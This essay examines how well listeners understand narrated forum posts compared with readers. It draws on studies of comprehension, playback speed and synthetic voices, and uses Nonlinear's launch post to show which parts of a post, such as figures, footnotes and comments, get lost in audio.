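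Both pilots put a player on every new post, which left no similar posts without audio to compare. The EA Forum could test whether audio replaces reading by delaying the narration of a random half of its posts by two weeks, then comparing how many people finished each post by reading or listening. If narration reduced reading by as much as it increased listening, it would mostly be replacing text. The forum would need to keep narration available on request during the trial, because people who can't easily read the page would lose most from the delay.

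## What listeners understand and what they miss

Total listening hours don't show how closely people followed what they heard. Psychologists have tested this, usually by having some people read a text and others listen to it, then asking both groups questions. The results are reassuring about facts but less so about arguments, which make up much of the writing on the forums.

### Reading compared with listening

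*Listening Ears or Reading Eyes* (Clinton-Lisell, 2021) combined 46 studies with 4,687 participants of various ages. The results are in Hedges' g, the gap between readers' and listeners' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive number means readers did better. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no true difference between reading and listening.

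| Comparison | g | p |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.07 | .23 |
| Questions about facts stated in the text | −0.01 | .93 |
| Questions about general understanding | 0.15 | .05 |
| Questions that require an inference | 0.36 | .02 |
| Readers set their own pace | 0.13 | .049 |
| The experimenter set the pace | −0.32 | .16 |

Overall, readers and listeners do not differ reliably in comprehension, and on plain facts they hardly differ. In Tech & Learning's *Listen Without Guilt*, Clinton-Lisell says listening is "not at all cheating." But readers do better on questions whose answers the text only implies, with an effect size of 0.36, which means the average reader would outscore about 64% of listeners. This gap matters more for forum posts than the overall average does, because following a case for or against a research plan requires constant inference.

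Readers may do better when they control their own pace because they can slow down at a hard sentence or look back at an earlier one. In these studies, they had an advantage only when they could do that. The evidence is weak, because 0.13 is barely statistically significant and the result for experimenter-paced reading could easily be due to chance.

Few experiments have used anything like a forum essay. The closest is probably *Reading by Ear or Eye*, a 2026 conference paper in which college students read or heard two excerpts from Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, a long argument that human life has been getting better. Preliminary results showed no difference in comprehension between audio and paper, although the students enjoyed paper more and felt more capable with it. Prior knowledge of the topic was the best predictor of their scores. If that holds for AI safety, a newcomer will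 struggle with a technical post in either form, and a regular reader of LessWrong can probably listen without understanding less.

### What happens at double speed

Most research on speed uses lectures. In *Learning in double time* (2021), Murphy, Hoover and colleagues randomly assigned 231 students to watch two recorded lectures at one of four speeds. One was about real estate appraisals and the other about the Roman Empire, and together they lasted 27 minutes at normal speed. The students couldn't pause or take notes. They answered 20 questions on each lecture immediately afterwards and another 20 at least a week later.

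| Speed | Score straight afterwards | Score at the later test |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 65% | 59% |
| 1.5x | 60% | 54% |
| 2x | 62% | 53% |
| 2.5x | 55% | 50% |

Only the gap between normal speed and 2.5x was statistically reliable, so Murphy and colleagues concluded that students could save time by watching at up to double speed. That may be slightly generous. A separate group of students who hadn't seen the lectures got 41% of the questions right, partly by guessing. At the later test, students who watched at normal speed scored 18 points higher than that group, and those who watched at double speed scored 12 points higher. The difference could be chance, but a third of the learning would be a lot to lose. But double speed took half the time, and someone who spent the time saved on a second lecture would probably have learned more in total.

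A larger review, covering 24 studies of lecture videos, found similar results at moderate speeds and worse results at high speeds. In a ScienceAlert article about the review, cognitive scientist Marcus Pearce gave the example of a class with an average score of 75% and a typical spread of 20 points. Playback at 1.5x would lower the average by about two points, and playback at 2.5x by about 17. One of the studies included people aged 61 to 94, whose scores fell more than those of younger adults. Moul (2025), in *Watching Videos At Higher Speeds May Save Time*, quotes the researchers' caution that people outside a laboratory can pause, rewind and choose their speed, which may reduce the loss.

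*Facilitating or hindering learning* (2025) combined 12 papers on sped-up teaching videos and found that faster playback lowered scores on remembering the material (g = −0.41) and on applying it to new problems (g = −0.50). These averages mix different speeds, so they don't show the speed at which scores start to fall. According to the paper, publication bias may also have exaggerated the effects.

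Podcasts have no slides, and sped-up speech is harder to follow from audio alone. Murphy and colleagues cite older research in which understanding of audio began to fall at around 275 words a minute. By TYPE III AUDIO's rule of 9,000 words an hour, or 150 a minute, its narrations would reach that speed at a little over 1.8x. The same speed setting isn't equivalent across apps, though. Nonlinear complained that many text-to-speech voices started out slower than human speech, so "2x" was closer to 1.75x.

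Chen, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested audio without pictures in *The Effect of Playback Speed and Distractions on the Comprehension of Audio*. Across four experiments, speeds of up to 2.5x did not impair test performance, but the researchers advised against going above 2x and found visual material especially useful at higher speeds. Phone calls, text messages and email notifications made no difference at normal or double speed, which is mildly encouraging for people who listen while doing chores. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that comprehension in Chen's study declined above 2.5x, but 2.5x was the fastest speed Chen described testing.

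The experiments consistently found that comprehension drops little at 1.5x, but their results for 2x conflict. None of them supports listening to a difficult argument at 3x, a speed some of Nonlinear's intended audience were used to. At TYPE III AUDIO's rate, 3x would be 450 words a minute. Pearce says people can still make out the words at that speed, but doubts they will remember them well.

### Human and synthetic voices

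Studies of teaching videos have often found that students learn more from a human voice than from a synthetic one. *Neural mechanisms of video learning influenced by pedagogical agents' image and voice*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of a course on programming algorithms. According to Silveira (2026), in *How does our visual mind retain information through our ears?*, Rodero and Lucas found in 2021 that people also understood and remembered stories better, and enjoyed them more, when a voice actor read them than when software did.

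These results go out of date quickly. *Text-to-Speech Software and Learning* (2019) already described research on narrators' voices as dated and limited in scope, and speech software has improved greatly since. *The impact of perceived human and computer interaction on collaborative learning* (2026) says people may remember less from older synthetic speech, but the best research systems are now almost indistinguishable from human speakers.

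Recent audiobook experiments mostly measure whether people like the voice. In *Who cares about artificial intelligence?*, audiobook listeners gave almost the same ratings to literary excerpts read by AI and by professional actors. *AI Voices and The Audiobook* describes a German experiment in which 500 people each heard four one-minute excerpts, with synthetic versions made using ElevenLabs. Listeners can notice an irritating voice within a minute, but such short excerpts can't show whether they could follow it through a 40-minute essay on deceptive AI. ElevenLabs also cost far more than the Azure voices used for the forum narrations, so these results may make the forums' software seem better than it is.

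The headline of the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* goes further, but the experiments behind it were designed to test whether cloned voices preserve voice disorders. The researchers cloned the voices of 12 people, six of whom had such disorders, and played listeners pairs of sentences. A clone may well be clearer than a person with a damaged voice, but this is weak evidence about how software compares with a trained narrator such as Perrin Walker.

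Knowing that a narration is synthetic may also affect how much listeners remember. In *The impact of perceived human and computer interaction on collaborative learning*, people remembered a route better when they thought they had learned it with a human partner instead of a computer, and the difference remained a week later. Learning a route with a partner is quite unlike listening to a podcast, but if the effect carried over, some listeners would remember less from a synthetic narration even if it sounded perfect.

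### Hartree's two claims about voices

Peter Hartree of TYPE III AUDIO was "pretty unsure" how much a familiar voice helps listeners. It plausibly does help, but his anecdotes can't separate the voice from everything else a regular listener gets used to. A person who has heard 200 posts in one voice has also practised fast listening and learned the forum's vocabulary. Pearce says it isn't known whether practice reduces how much listeners miss at fast playback speeds. TYPE III AUDIO could learn more by playing new posts to regular listeners at double speed, half in the familiar voice and half in an equally clear unfamiliar one, and then asking questions about the content.

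Hartree's company also thought that expressive voices were harder to understand at high speed. Silveira's undergraduate thesis comes closest to testing this. In it, 24 adults listened to an excerpt from the audiobook of Abby Jimenez's novel *Yours Truly* at 1x, 1.4x or 1.8x. They answered some questions about facts and others that depended on the narrator's pitch, stress or pauses. Answers about facts stayed fairly accurate at higher speeds, but accuracy dropped more on the questions that depended on delivery.

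With about eight listeners at each speed, this is very weak evidence. It also supports a weaker claim than the company's. If speed destroys what a narrator's tone conveys, an expressive voice loses its advantage over a flat one but doesn't necessarily become worse. A proper test would compare expressive and flat readings of the same post at normal and double speed. Emphasis matters in essays as well as novels, and LessWrong listeners complained in 2023 about stress on the wrong words.

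### One post, heard instead of read

Even when a post is easy to read, listeners understand some parts and miss others. Nonlinear's launch post, for example, has no formulas, but it has a chain of reasoning, a numerical example, two footnotes, many links and 94 comments.

Listeners can follow Nonlinear's account of how research improves the world. Nonlinear says that a researcher reaches better conclusions, other people read them and make better decisions, and the world improves. It then repeats this as phrases joined by arrows and says that it is working on the third step. The arrows don't help in audio, and a listener may lose count of the steps, but the same sentence explains that the third step means getting more people to engage with research, so nothing important is lost.

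The numerical example, in which 100 commuters hear a report and help to nearly triple its value, is harder to follow. It takes about a minute and a half to read aloud and contains more than twenty figures, some of which repeat with different meanings. "100" is the number of hours of research, readers on the forum, extra readers from Facebook, and listeners. "1,000" is the number of people to whom the report is relevant, the dollars of good that each of them does, and the dollars of good per hour of work. A reader can sort these out by looking back at the page, but a listener has to rely on memory.

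Listeners still get the conclusion, because the example ends by saying in words that the researcher has "nearly tripled" their impact. But they are less likely to notice that the example treats every commuter as someone to whom the report is relevant. The word "relevant" appears early in the example but is missing from the sentence about commuters, which comes almost a minute later. Noticing the omission takes the kind of inference on which Clinton-Lisell's readers did better than listeners.

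Nonlinear's next argument compares a 50% rise in one researcher's readership with a 1% rise in the whole forum's. Listeners can follow it easily because they only have to remember two percentages, and the explanation comes right after.

The first footnote gives exceptions to the claim that unread research has no impact, such as a researcher who acts on their own findings or one whose work improves another researcher's conclusions. Depending on the software, a listener hears these exceptions several minutes after the claim, or not at all. The second footnote gives the karma thresholds, which a casual listener doesn't need but an author does if they want to know whether the library will include their posts.

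Nonlinear tells anyone who wants their work left out to "just fill out this form". An author who only heard the episode would learn that the form existed but not where to find it. Listeners would also miss the links to the form for reporting mispronunciations and to a meme about people who had binged on a Harry Potter audiobook.

The most important thing listeners miss is the comments. In the post, the right to opt out is "a side note", but readers argued at length in the comments about copyright and whether Nonlinear should have asked authors first. A listener would have heard Nonlinear's position and not known that anyone disputed it.

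Listeners would miss more of a more technical post. David Lorell's post, which uses LaTeX 86 times, presumably has many steps that work like the numerical example and fewer that end in a plain sentence. Graphs are a similar problem, because listeners can learn from a spoken note that a line goes up, but readers can also see whether the points are widely scattered, and wide scatter is often the best reason to doubt the line.

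### Ways to put the missing parts back

Several listeners have asked for narrated comments, but choosing them is difficult. One listener proposed a 40-upvote threshold to Nonlinear. Based on the scores later shown on the launch post's page, that rule would have included a request for audio versions of Open Philanthropy's reports (48 karma) but left out Kirsten's objection about copyright (8 karma). Popular comments are often thanks or requests, so an editor would do better to look for the strongest objection and any correction the author has accepted.

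Timing is also a problem, because many episodes come out before the discussion has finished. A short follow-up episode a week or two later could cover the best criticism and say whether the author has changed their mind. That would be particularly useful for posts that turn out to be wrong.

Links in episode descriptions are easy to add and now standard. They help most people only after they have finished listening, because someone washing dishes or walking a dog won't stop to open a web page. Listeners can then find the footnotes, graphs and comments they missed, if they remember to open the link.

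Chapter marks let a listener skip an appendix or return to a section, which is the closest audio gets to skimming. For a single confusing sentence, a rewind button is better. Nonlinear found that headphone pause buttons didn't work with some text-to-speech apps, which it called exasperating for anyone who gets interrupted a lot. Ordinary podcast apps don't have this problem.

Murphy and colleagues found that students who watched a lecture twice at double speed did no better than students who watched it once at normal speed, unless the second viewing came immediately before the test. A listener preparing for a reading group is therefore better off saving the replay until just before the group meets.

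Some people follow the text on a screen while they listen. A commenter on the EA Forum pilot loved that NaturalReader and Speechify, two text-to-speech apps, highlight words as they read them aloud. Clinton-Lisell's *Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only?* (2023) reviewed 30 studies with 1,945 participants and found only a trivial overall benefit to comprehension. When people could read at their own pace, adding audio made no reliable difference (g = 0.06). Clinton-Lisell thought that struggling readers and people learning a second language might benefit more, but there were too few studies to be sure.

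Those studies compared audio and text together with text alone. A podcast listener who adds the text gains the graphs and the ability to look back, so the improvement is probably larger. But reading along requires sitting down with a screen, which rules out most situations in which people listen.

Authors can also easily help listeners by ending a paragraph of figures with the result in words, which works much better in audio than ending with an equation. This also helps readers who skip the equation, and there are probably quite a few of them.

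### Compared with not reading at all

People who listen while driving or washing up would otherwise have heard music, another podcast or nothing, so their listening should not be compared with a careful reading at a desk.

In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, students who watched lectures at 2.5x, the speed with the worst results, scored 50% on the later test, against 41% for a control group that had never seen the lectures. They gained half as much as students who watched at normal speed, in 40% of the time. This is only a rough guide to how much people learn from AI safety narrations with partial attention, because the lectures were about real estate and the questions were multiple choice or true or false.

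Half-following a narration is safer with a news round-up, where the listener still learns some of the news, than with an argument. The listener may remember an argument's bold conclusion, forget the condition that made it reasonable, and repeat the conclusion to other people. This seems like a real problem for posts about whether AI will kill everyone, where much of the disagreement is about such conditions. The problem is smaller if the listener uses the narration to find posts worth reading properly.

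Listening is a much better trade-off for people who can't comfortably read the page. A listener with failing eyesight loses the graphs and perhaps some footnotes, but may have struggled to read them anyway. The trade-off is worst for someone who would have read a post closely at a desk and instead plays it at double speed on a run. They save time but lose the chance to look back, probably miss more of the inferences, and may never see a comment that points out a mistake in the post.
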